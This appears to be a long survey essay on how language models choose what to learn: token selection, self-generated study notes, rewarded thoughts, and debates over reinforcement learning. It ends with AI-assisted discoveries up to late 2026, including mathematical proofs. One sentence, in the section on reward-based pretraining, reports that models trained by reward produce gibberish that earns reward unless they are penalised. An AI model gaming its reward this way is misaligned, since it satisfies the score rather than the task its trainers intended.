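A language model in ordinary training faces noise just as an agent in front of a television does. Training corrects its guess at every word in its data, including serial numbers and typing errors that it could never learn to predict, and phrases that it already predicts almost perfectly. Researchers have tried letting the model, or a program that uses its predictions, choose which words to learn from, how to study a text, and what to think before guessing.

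### Choosing the words

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured how much of ordinary training is useful. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell notably on only 26% of these tokens. It was low throughout on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%.

Their remedy uses a second model, the reference model, which first learns from a small collection of high-quality text. For each token in the main training data, a program then computes

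excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model,

and the main model learns only from the tokens with the largest excess. In the experiment with the smaller model, it kept 60% of them.

Suppose a sentence reads "Cell 48213 failed because lithium had plated the anode". The model in training and the reference model both give the serial number a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so both have a loss of about 11.5 and the excess loss is zero. Both predict "the" well, so its excess is about zero too. On "plated", the model in training has a loss of 4 and the reference model has a loss of 1.5. The excess is 2.5, so the model learns from that word. A learner that selected words only by high loss would have picked the serial number.

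With this rule, the smaller model averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics tests, against 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 55.8% to 66.2%. That is close to DeepSeekMath's 68.4%, which took training on 500 billion tokens instead of 15 billion.

The reference collection determines what counts as worth learning, and the rule has no goals of its own. People curated part of that collection, and GPT models wrote the rest. When Lin, Gou and colleagues worked without high-quality reference data, the average gain was at most 3.3 points.

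*Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) applies the same subtraction to whole batches of captioned pictures, using a method called JEST. The model learns to match each picture to its caption among all the captions in the batch, so a picture's value depends on the rest of the batch. A photograph of a lithium cell, for example, is easier to match among photographs of dogs than among photographs of other cells. JEST therefore builds each batch in stages, favouring pictures that are hard for the model but easy for the reference model, given the pictures already chosen.

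Models trained this way matched a standard model with up to 13 times fewer training steps. Scoring the candidates also takes computation, but a version that scored them at low resolution needed about a tenth of the standard model's total computation, including the scoring. Choosing the pictures with the highest loss gave smaller gains, which shrank faster as the selection became stricter.

More recent methods also select whole problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt each mathematics problem up to 256 times. They sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs and use this to choose what it should practise. They sort the problems again after each round of training, so the choice of material changes as the model improves.

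Rho-1 and JEST help a model learn faster from material that people have already written. Neither experiment looked for new concepts. Their results weaken the idea that a learner needs wants of its own to avoid wasting effort on noise, because subtracting one loss from another prevents much of that waste. But the difference in loss doesn't measure how important a subject is, so a learner can't use it to decide whether batteries matter more than shirts.

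### Studying a text

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a document and proposes several ways to study that particular material, such as putting the events on a timeline, writing a quiz, or linking a new fact to a familiar one. It then applies each strategy separately, and the resulting texts become training data.

In one version, the model also receives information about the type of test it will take. It first generates questions that might appear on the test, then proposes strategies for learning to answer them. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly without seeing the documents again.

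| Training on the documents | Obscure facts from Wikipedia | Facts from company reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Repeating them | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading with the test in mind | 66.3% | 61.5% |

On the Wikipedia questions, Active Reading did about as well as giving the untrained model the right documents, which scored 65.9%. On the full set of company-report questions, many of which require reasoning, Active Reading scored only 26.8%, compared with 44.4% when the documents were provided.

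Knowing the purpose of the study raised scores by three points on one test and lowered them by almost five on the other. Both effects are small compared with the gain from using varied strategies. This is some evidence that a learner doesn't need a specific goal to study well, at least when someone has already chosen the documents.

Variety probably also explains why Active Reading keeps helping as it generates more text. Adding paraphrases soon stopped helping, presumably because a page can be reworded in only so many ways, but Active Reading was still improving results at 4 billion generated words. Lin and colleagues then applied it to all 6 million articles they took from Wikipedia, which produced a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model answered factual questions more accurately than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

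The model in Active Reading proposes strategies, but it never finds out which ones work. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, added that feedback. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five sets of notes, mostly listing what the passage implies.
2. For each set, a copy of the model trains on the notes.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
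4. The original model trains to write notes like those that produced the best score.

Before this training, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised its score only to 33.5%, and adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of SEAL with 50 passages each, the model wrote better notes, and training with them raised the score to 47.0%. Taking notes therefore accounts for 6.2 of the 13.5 points gained over training on the passage alone, and learning to take better notes accounts for the other 7.3.

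On single passages, notes from GPT-4.1, a much more capable model, gave 46.3%. But when the weaker model studied 200 passages together, GPT-4.1's notes gave 39.4%, while its own notes gave 41.0% before SEAL and 43.8% after. People who choose their own examples sometimes learn more from them than an onlooker does, and notes may similarly work best for the model that wrote them. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the single-passage results suggest the opposite.

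SEAL's model is an agent in the sense used here, because it has learned to favour notes for their effect on its later answers. Zweiger and colleagues also let a small model choose how to train itself on visual puzzles, such as by rotating the examples or changing the learning rate. After it learned to choose, 72.5% of the training plans it proposed for new puzzles led to a correct answer, up from 20%. But the researchers had picked only puzzles that the model could solve with some choice of settings, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people.

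Byrnes wants a system whose weights keep changing as it works, and SEAL partly does this. But it gradually forgets earlier passages as it studies new ones, and testing each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds. It also needs ready-made questions about every passage, so people still decide what is worth knowing. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

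A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), describes a more general version in which the system could write any program to update itself, including one that collects new data. Its experiments cover only training data and training settings. In both Active Reading and SEAL's passage experiments, the answers were already in the text, so the gains are in learning known facts.

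### Rewarding a thought for what it predicts

Choosing what to think can also help a model predict. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a short thought after every token of ordinary web text before predicting what came next. The model wrote several thoughts at each point, and training made a thought more likely if it helped the model predict the next few tokens better than the others did on average.

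At first the thoughts made the model's predictions worse, because it had to learn to use them as well as write them. Zelikman and colleagues added a small network that set how much the model relied on the prediction made after thinking. The thoughts helped most with words that were hard to predict. Without training on the tests, the model's score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on school mathematics and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) then used further training to return such a model to ordinary prediction, aiming to keep the benefit without the written thoughts.

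Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, used a simpler reward. The model thinks, then guesses the next word, and receives 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. They redraw LeCun's cake with cherries, which stand for reinforcement learning, all through it instead of one on top. Like Rho-1, their method skips easy words. A small model estimates how uncertain each next word is, and the main model trains only where the uncertainty is high.

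The experiment started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length. On the hardest of three sets of words, it guessed 20.4% correctly without thinking, but only 1.4% when it thought first. After training, it guessed 23.8% correctly with thinking, about as well as a model more than twice its size. So the model had to learn how to think about this task, even though it was already good at thinking about mathematics problems.

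A reward of 1 or 0 ignores how much a thought helped. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, measure that directly:

reward = ln p(word | text, thought) − ln p̄(word | text).

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next word after generating the thought, and p̄ is the probability a slowly updated copy of the model assigns to the same word without thinking.

Suppose the text reads "The battery has twelve two-volt cells in series, so it supplies ___ volts". The copy gives "24" a probability of 0.2. The model writes the thought "voltages add up in series" and then gives "24" a probability of 0.4. The reward for the thought is ln 0.4 − ln 0.2 = ln 2, or about 0.69. The reward would be about −0.69 for a thought about the price of lead that lowered the probability to 0.1, and zero for a thought that left it at 0.2.

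Training compares each thought's score with the average for thoughts written at the same point. If a useful thought scores 0.69 and a harmless but useless one scores 0, the average is about 0.35, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the reduction in prediction loss. Suppose "24" comes next in 80% of such texts and "about" in the other 20%. If a thought doubles the model's probability for "24" and halves it for "about", its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.42, and the average loss falls by the same amount. Csaky's reward for learning progress has the same form, but it measures the improvement from updating the model rather than from a thought.

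A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 30.3% on mathematics and science tests before it was trained to think and 36.0% afterward. Ordinary training on the same text raised the average to only 30.9%. Because writing thoughts takes a lot of computing, Hatamizadeh and colleagues also gave ordinary training an equal amount of computing, which let it use 35 times as much text. It reached 38.0%, compared with 43.4% for the model trained to think. With equal computing, training with their reward produced a score of 42.9%, compared with 35.7% for a reward of 1 or 0.

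Much of the advantage disappeared after further training, however. RLP raised the average score of a model with 12 billion parameters from 42.8% to 61.3%. After both versions received the same further training, which included rewards for correct answers, the version without RLP scored 65.3% and the version with it scored 68.1%. The lead had shrunk from 18.5 points to 2.8, so later training would have produced most of RLP's gain in this model anyway.

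### A chooser that only wants to predict

These methods fall between the two camps. A model that favours thoughts because they tend to improve its predictions is an agent in the sense used here, but its only goal is to predict its data, the same goal as a system with no agent.

Byrnes could take this as evidence that good prediction requires choosing what to think. Ruthenis could reply that nobody had to give the model an interest in batteries. Zelikman and colleagues point out that, in principle, thoughts give no advantage to a model that already predicts perfectly. Choosing what to think makes up for limited computing, as in Russell and Wefald's theory. RLP's reward is close to the value of a computation in that theory, with good prediction as the only goal and no penalty for time.

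The model still doesn't choose its subject. People supply the text, which determines what subjects the model learns to think about. In the RLP experiments, a program also picked one word at random from each document for the model to think about.

The reward also depends on what people wrote, even when it was false. A model trained this way on physics texts from 1900 would get a negative reward for a thought that questioned the ether, the substance that physicists believed carried light, because the thought would make it worse at predicting an author who believed in the ether. The thought could earn a positive reward only where the texts reported measurements that the ether theory predicted badly, and such passages would be rare. A base model has the same problem, but rewarding thoughts could worsen the problem by teaching the model to reason like the authors as well as write like them.

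Training like this could still lead to a new concept if the concept made many known results easier to predict. The experiments did not test this. The models got better at predicting words and answering exam questions, which again shows better use of known ideas.

### Starting from reward

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) go further in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* and propose putting reward before prediction. They argue that most text records what people concluded but leaves out how they got there. A model that reads "5 + 3 = 8" and "2 + 1 = 3" can reduce its loss by learning that an equals sign tends to follow a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. They think a model picks up many such shortcuts, and that later training by reward can't fully undo them.

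Part of their evidence comes from two deliberately strange programming languages. One has only eight commands, and in the other, Befunge, a program can run in any direction across a grid. They gave language models the full rules and some worked examples, then set tasks that are easy in ordinary languages. In the eight-command language, GPT-4o printed two-letter words correctly 13% of the time after ten examples. OpenAI's o1, which had learned to reason from reward, did so 65% of the time. But o1 sorted a list of five items only 1% of the time, and none of the models could calculate factorials in Befunge.

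The models were from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence of what models can do now. The comparison with o1 also supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. It suggests that reward helps a model apply what it knows in an unfamiliar setting, but o1 had learned from prediction before it was trained with reward.

The most direct test used Go on a small board. One network learned only from reward, starting from random play. Another first learned to imitate games by the top 100 players and then learned from reward, with a penalty for departing too far from the play it had imitated. The network trained only on reward won 66% of its games against the other under a mild penalty, and 92% under a strict one. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned without human games, had earlier surpassed AlphaGo.

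Han and colleagues accept that both networks could play equally well without the penalty and with unlimited training. Much of the handicap therefore comes from the penalty. They reply that language models need such a penalty because, without it, the models learn to produce gibberish that earns reward.

They also trained a small language model to pick out vectors at right angles to a given vector. Training by reward alone raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. When it first trained on questions with bare answers, it got all the training questions right but only 80% of the new ones. It had learned to answer at once instead of working through the steps, so the later reward had no worked steps to reinforce. The experiment is a good reason not to train on bare answers, but it doesn't show that pretraining by prediction is a mistake, because every version of the model had already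 learned language that way.

None of these experiments trained a language model from scratch by reward, because a model that starts by writing at random might never produce a sentence that earns one. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token sentence about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts, so it might never find a rewarded sentence even if there were a great many. Han and colleagues propose training first on games and puzzles that use only a few symbols, then transferring the reasoning skills to language. They also propose storing knowledge in a separate memory, so that the reasoning component processes only a little text at a time and is exposed to fewer coincidental patterns it could learn.

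They admit that badly chosen puzzles could narrow a model's thinking just as text might. For now, prediction is the only known way to get a language model to the point where it can learn from reward. Their argument is stronger as a warning that a model may learn habits from prediction that get in the way of invention.

### Whether reward adds abilities

Training a model with reward after it has learned by prediction might teach it to solve new kinds of problem, or might only make it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving the base model many attempts.

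They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%, because it will almost certainly solve each problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training by reward then raises its chance on the first problem to 60% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. Its average pass@1 rises to 30%, and its pass@256 falls to 50%. The model now does much better on single attempts, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

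Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained by reward did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

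With that many attempts, a model might just guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution used correct reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

They also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. It gave them high probabilities, comparable to those of its own most typical solutions. But a model trained on a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that its base model couldn't. So in these experiments models learned new methods from reading but not from practice, which is roughly the reverse of what you would expect from Byrnes's argument.

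*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, cites a formal argument for the same conclusion. If the base model can't produce any correct answers, this family of training methods can't make progress. Cai and colleagues explain why. The usual method has the model attempt a problem several times and scores each attempt by

advantage = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

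with a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training favours the successful attempt. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, this happens more than 99% of the time.

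That is a serious obstacle for invention, since the problems worth inventing for are the ones nobody has solved. But the obstacle applies to each problem separately, and practice on one problem can help with another. In the earlier example of an eight-step invention, a base model that guessed among the ten options at each step would almost never succeed. If easier problems use the same steps one or two at a time, practice on those might teach it to get each step right 90% of the time. It would then succeed in nearly half of its attempts, even though it had never been rewarded for the whole invention.

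### Training for longer, or with a little help

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, is the best-known evidence that training by reward can give a language model new abilities. The researchers trained a small model by reward for much longer than usual, on a mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy, and occasionally replaced that copy with the latest version so that the model could keep improving. They reported that the trained model solved some kinds of problem that its base model could not solve, however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest on the tasks where the base model was weakest.

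ProRL and Yue and colleagues may both be right about the models they tested. A short training run on familiar mathematics may mostly make a model more reliable, while a long run on varied puzzles gives it more chances to use skills from one problem on another.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports some support for both. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training by reward and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the improvement from short training came from putting answers in the required format. But when training continued for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring was lenient about formatting.

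Cai and colleagues used a teacher to overcome the zero-advantage problem. They sorted problems by difficulty, then took ten that the model could barely solve and ten that it couldn't solve in 256 attempts. The model studied the teacher's worked solutions to these twenty, then trained on a larger set with reinforcement learning. They repeated this for three rounds.

Across five models, training with a few examples from a teacher raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary training by reward lowered it by 0.5. Because the new methods came from the teacher, this is evidence that models can learn known ideas efficiently, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find an idea that no teacher has.

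### A few decisions

By October 2026, researchers still disagreed about what training by reward adds. To study this, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, combined a base model with 4 billion parameters and a copy of it trained by reward. The base model generated the solution, but whenever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, they used the trained model's choice. The choices differed at only about 4% of tokens.

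On 120 competition problems, the base model solved 10.0% per attempt and the trained model 19.3%. The combination solved 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the trained model's gain over the base model. Its solutions were about as long as the trained model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's, because each token taken from the trained model changed what the base model wrote next.

Some of these decisions were simple. The trained model began its solutions with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with the same word produced 35% of the gain. The word presumably prompts a style of working that the model had already learned from its training data. Later choices contributed more and were harder to imitate. Inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule, to make the base model reconsider, didn't have the same effect. Using the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement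 raised its score only to 14.7%, so the choice of token at those points mattered.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward only makes a model favour solutions that were already likely. They sampled from the base model in a way that made its likely solutions even more likely. This helped by a few points on easier problems but brought no consistent gain on the competition problems. The sampling method worked less well on long solutions, and more of them ended without an answer, so a better method might help more.

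This result partly reconciles Byrnes with Pachocki, who thinks reward mostly brings out what prediction has already taught. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, so prediction had supplied nearly all the knowledge and technique. The base model lacked good judgement about which way to go at a few points, and Byrnes had said in 2021 that a thinker has to learn this from success and failure. The trained model had that judgement, but its attempts were somewhat less varied. Given 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. A system looking for an invention may need only one success, so a model that makes fewer good decisions but tries a wider range of things could be the better choice.

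These were small models working on problems with known answers, and pass@k counts each solved problem separately, whereas a new concept should make a whole family of problems easier. In a test that none of these experiments included, researchers could take an intermediate idea, such as a new definition, from a reward-trained model's solution and add it to the base model's prompt. If the base model then solved many other problems that it had failed 256 times, and the idea was absent from its training data, training with reward would have produced a new concept that prediction alone had not.

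## Systems that have made discoveries

Systems larger than those in the reward experiments have made discoveries, including the shapes of proteins, unfamiliar ways of playing chess and, in the autumn of 2026, proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Nearly all of these systems combined prediction with reward or search.

| System | What it learned by prediction | Reward or search | Who chose the problem | New concept |
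|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein shapes, from measured examples | Almost none | Biologists | None reported |
| AlphaZero | The outcomes of its own games and searches | Both | Its designers, who chose the game | Yes, by its makers' tests |
| AlphaEvolve | Text and code | Search over programs | People, who also wrote the scoring rule | Mostly new constructions |
| OpenAI's internal model (local smoothing) | Text | Both | A mathematician posed it in 1991 | A new equation whose wider use is unknown |
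| Claude, with Levent Alpöge (Riemann) | Text | Both | Alpöge | Possibly |
| Cogentic, with Carlo Pagano (Cohen–Lenstra) | Text | Both | Two mathematicians posed it in 1984 | Too early to know |

### A predictor of protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. It learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades. It also learned to fill in hidden amino acids in sets of related sequences from different species, much as a text model fills in hidden words. Those sets contain clues about shape because, if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a matching change in the other.

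DeepMind then had one version of AlphaFold predict the shapes of about 350,000 more sequences and added the high-confidence predictions to the training data. A fixed rule therefore selected part of the data, and nothing in the system sought out particular proteins to learn about. In a 2020 contest on unpublished protein shapes, AlphaFold's typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with almost three for the next best entry.

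AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million protein shapes. These are new facts, but people still have to decide which of them matter. In 2024, Victoria Deneke and colleagues wanted to know how sperm attach to eggs, so they used AlphaFold to look for sperm proteins that fit together. AlphaFold predicted that a little-studied protein called Tmem81 joins two others, and experiments on fish and mice showed that males need Tmem81 to be fertile. People chose the data before AlphaFold was trained and the questions afterwards, which is close to the arrangement in Ruthenis's first and third replies.

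AlphaFold may also have learned more than it needed to match shapes to sequences. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found in 2022 that it could distinguish good candidate shapes from bad ones without any related sequences. They concluded that it had learned an approximation of the energy that a real protein minimises as it folds. If so, AlphaFold got closer to the underlying physics than the network that learned planetary orbits. But Roney and Ovchinnikov knew what to test for because biologists already had the concept of folding energy.

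### Chess concepts that people didn't have

AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and played 44 million training games against itself. Its network gives each possible move a probability and forecasts who will win. Before each move, a search program tries out continuations, guided by the network. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a),

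where v is the forecast, z is the actual result of the game, p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to that move.

Suppose the network gives a quiet pawn move a probability of 0.1, but the search uses 400 of its 800 trials on that move because the continuations keep turning out well. The target is then 0.5, and training raises the move's score in proportion to the difference, 0.4. Training corrects a language model in the same way when the model gives the word "frozen" too low a probability. AlphaZero's network learns entirely by prediction, so the usual contrast between prediction and reward doesn't distinguish it from a language model. But the network predicts the results of games and searches that AlphaZero itself chose.

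Search during play adds a great deal of strength. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that plays Go, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone. By the standard formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Even that network owed its skill to searches during training. Likewise, Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a transformer to predict evaluations that the chess program Stockfish had produced by searching. The transformer reached grandmaster level in fast online games without doing any search itself.

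Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the network that human players lacked. They took positions in which the search clearly preferred one line of play to another, and compared the network's activations along the two lines. They then looked for a direction v in the space of activations such that

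v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for each pair, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the rejected one. They favoured directions with few non-zero entries, which are more likely to represent a single idea.

Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if it passed two tests. First, after training on positions that illustrated the concept, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to choose better moves in other positions of the same kind. Second, patterns from AlphaZero's games had to reconstruct the concept more accurately than patterns from top human games. Passing this test would suggest that people didn't already have the concept.

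Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions built around the concepts that remained. They next studied AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions, and finally attempted new ones. All four found AlphaZero's move more often at the end than at the beginning. The sample is very small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The concepts often combined familiar ideas, such as giving up material for a better position, in ways that went against what the players had learned.

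These are the best-documented new concepts to come out of any AI system. They were absent from the training data, which contained no human games, and they helped both a weaker network and human experts with further problems. The method also partly solves a problem with the orbit networks, where researchers needed the concept of force before they could look for it. Schut and colleagues needed only pairs of better and worse lines of play, which the search supplied, so they didn't have to name a concept in advance.

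AlphaZero is an agent that chose its own data, which favours Byrnes's view. But chess has fixed rules, clear results and a perfect simulator that takes almost no compute to run. AlphaZero could test a strange idea thousands of times in an afternoon, and nobody can test an idea for a battery that often.

### A language model inside a search loop

AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, starts from a language model that already contains a lot of knowledge about programming and mathematics. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), a Korean newspaper report, describes how it works. The model writes many candidate solutions as computer programs, the system keeps roughly the best tenth, and the model builds on those. This can go on for tens of thousands of rounds. People choose the problem and write the rule that scores each program.

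The score gives the kind of step-by-step feedback that would make the eight-step invention much easier to find. AlphaEvolve used such a score to find a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, the best general one until then, uses 49.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It mostly matched the best known solutions, and it improved on some. The improvements were new constructions more than new concepts, although Tao looked for ideas in the examples AlphaEvolve produced and began writing two further papers from them.

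DeepMind also ran AlphaEvolve without its evolutionary loop, so that the model kept revising the original program, and the results were worse. A later system, AlphaProof Nexus, used a language model, a specialised prover and an evolving population of proof sketches to prove nine of the 353 open Paul Erdős problems it attempted. But The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a much simpler version could prove the same nine with only Gemini 3.1 Pro and a program that checked each step and returned error messages, although it cost more on the hardest problems.

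So the elaborate system around a model may matter less as the model improves. But the simple version still tried things, found its errors and tried again, and training by reward had already shaped Gemini.

The specialised prover, AlphaProof, comes closer to what Byrnes asked for. It trained by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal statements. According to Dong-A Ilbo, it can also generate millions of variants of a hard problem while working on it, and learn from solving them. Its weights therefore change as it works, and the problem determines what it practises on, though people still supply the problem.

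### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

In March 2026, while arguing about the linear algebra textbook, Byrnes said mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. Models have since proved hundreds of open conjectures, so there is now much more evidence for judging his remark.

The first prominent case came in May. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a slightly adjusted square grid was close to the best arrangement. An OpenAI model found a better one using algebraic number theory, which hardly anyone would have thought relevant. The natural way to generalise the grid is to take larger and larger pieces of one richer number system, but Will Sawin of Princeton explains in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* that this leads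 back to Erdős's bound. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at every step.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom thinks that to solve the problem, a person would have needed to spend a long time on it, try to prove Erdős wrong, translate Erdős's construction into number fields, and know a specialised theory well. The last two conditions concern technique and knowledge, which a model can get from reading, while the first two concern what to spend effort on. OpenAI chose the problem, but the model itself pursued the possibility that Erdős was wrong.

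Mathematicians and writers disagreed about how original the proof was. An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) describes it as a clever use of existing ideas with no genuinely new techniques. In Physics World, the number theorist Arul Shankar takes it as evidence that models can have original and ingenious ideas. Much of the disagreement is about whether using a standard tool in an unlikely field counts as new. Judging the proof by its later use avoids that question. OpenAI reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the proof had already inspired further work.

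That August release contained ten more results. One showed that some groups are not sofic, meaning that simpler, finite groups can't approximate them in a certain way. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first. After reading it as he would a human paper, he told Scientific American that it was less novel than it looked because it combined ideas from the literature. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown agreed at the time that the model, Astra, wasn't building new branches of mathematics.

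On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. One was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out certain zeros of the function that governs how the primes are spread. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) say in *On mass-produced math* that the proof contains a new sieve, a method for counting numbers without certain factors, but that its stated contribution is to make two existing methods work together. They quote a verdict of "nothing much" on the proof's originality. Another result showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had tried to prove this by using a certain kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the model found a proof that avoids that step. A predictor that only imitated experts would probably have kept trying their approach.

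The local smoothing conjecture followed on October 26. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that, although a wave can become extremely concentrated at one moment, it can't stay that way for long, so its focusing is usually much milder than in the worst case. People proved this in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension. According to 杨 (2026) in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation.

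The theorem makes other problems easier because it implies both the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, but mathematicians knew of these implications long before it was proved. The auxiliary equation would count as a new concept only if people or models used it, or equations built the same way, to prove other things. OpenAI calls the manuscripts from this release "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the manuscripts mean.

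A new idea can also be easy to miss. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an OpenAI proof in his own field that explains routine preliminaries at length but presents its crucial step, a way of lining up a set of quantum states, as if it were obvious. As a specialist, he recognised that step as the interesting part. Nobody has yet read most of the hundreds of other papers that closely.

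### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how far the primes depart from their average spacing. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20, 2026 that he and Claude had proved the conjecture.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Tao, who had said in March that people value such problems because solving them probably takes a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. For that reason, the proof is an unusually good test of Byrnes's claim.

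Alpöge's note, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, traces the argument to one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a simpler version of the problem. Stepanov wanted to show that certain curves have few points. He constructed a function that equals zero at every one of those points, several times over. A polynomial of degree D can have at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has m of them at each of N points, then

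N·m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

With D = 1,000 and m = 20, there can be at most 50 points. The limit is this low because of the repeats, or multiplicity, which come from making a function's derivatives vanish too. Whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so the argument doesn't carry over to the primes.

Alpöge says that he set the direction by combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and guided the work towards the corresponding real setting. There he and Claude considered chaining theta lifts, which are an established way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate some of the missing multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum over the numbers up to a million would use 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish his colleagues.

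The chain of lifts looks like a better candidate for a new concept than anything in the earlier proofs. Its parts already existed, as the parts of the matrix did, but it substitutes for something that number theorists had lacked. It has also worked more than once, because the method extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of functions closely resembling the original. A use in another area would be stronger evidence.

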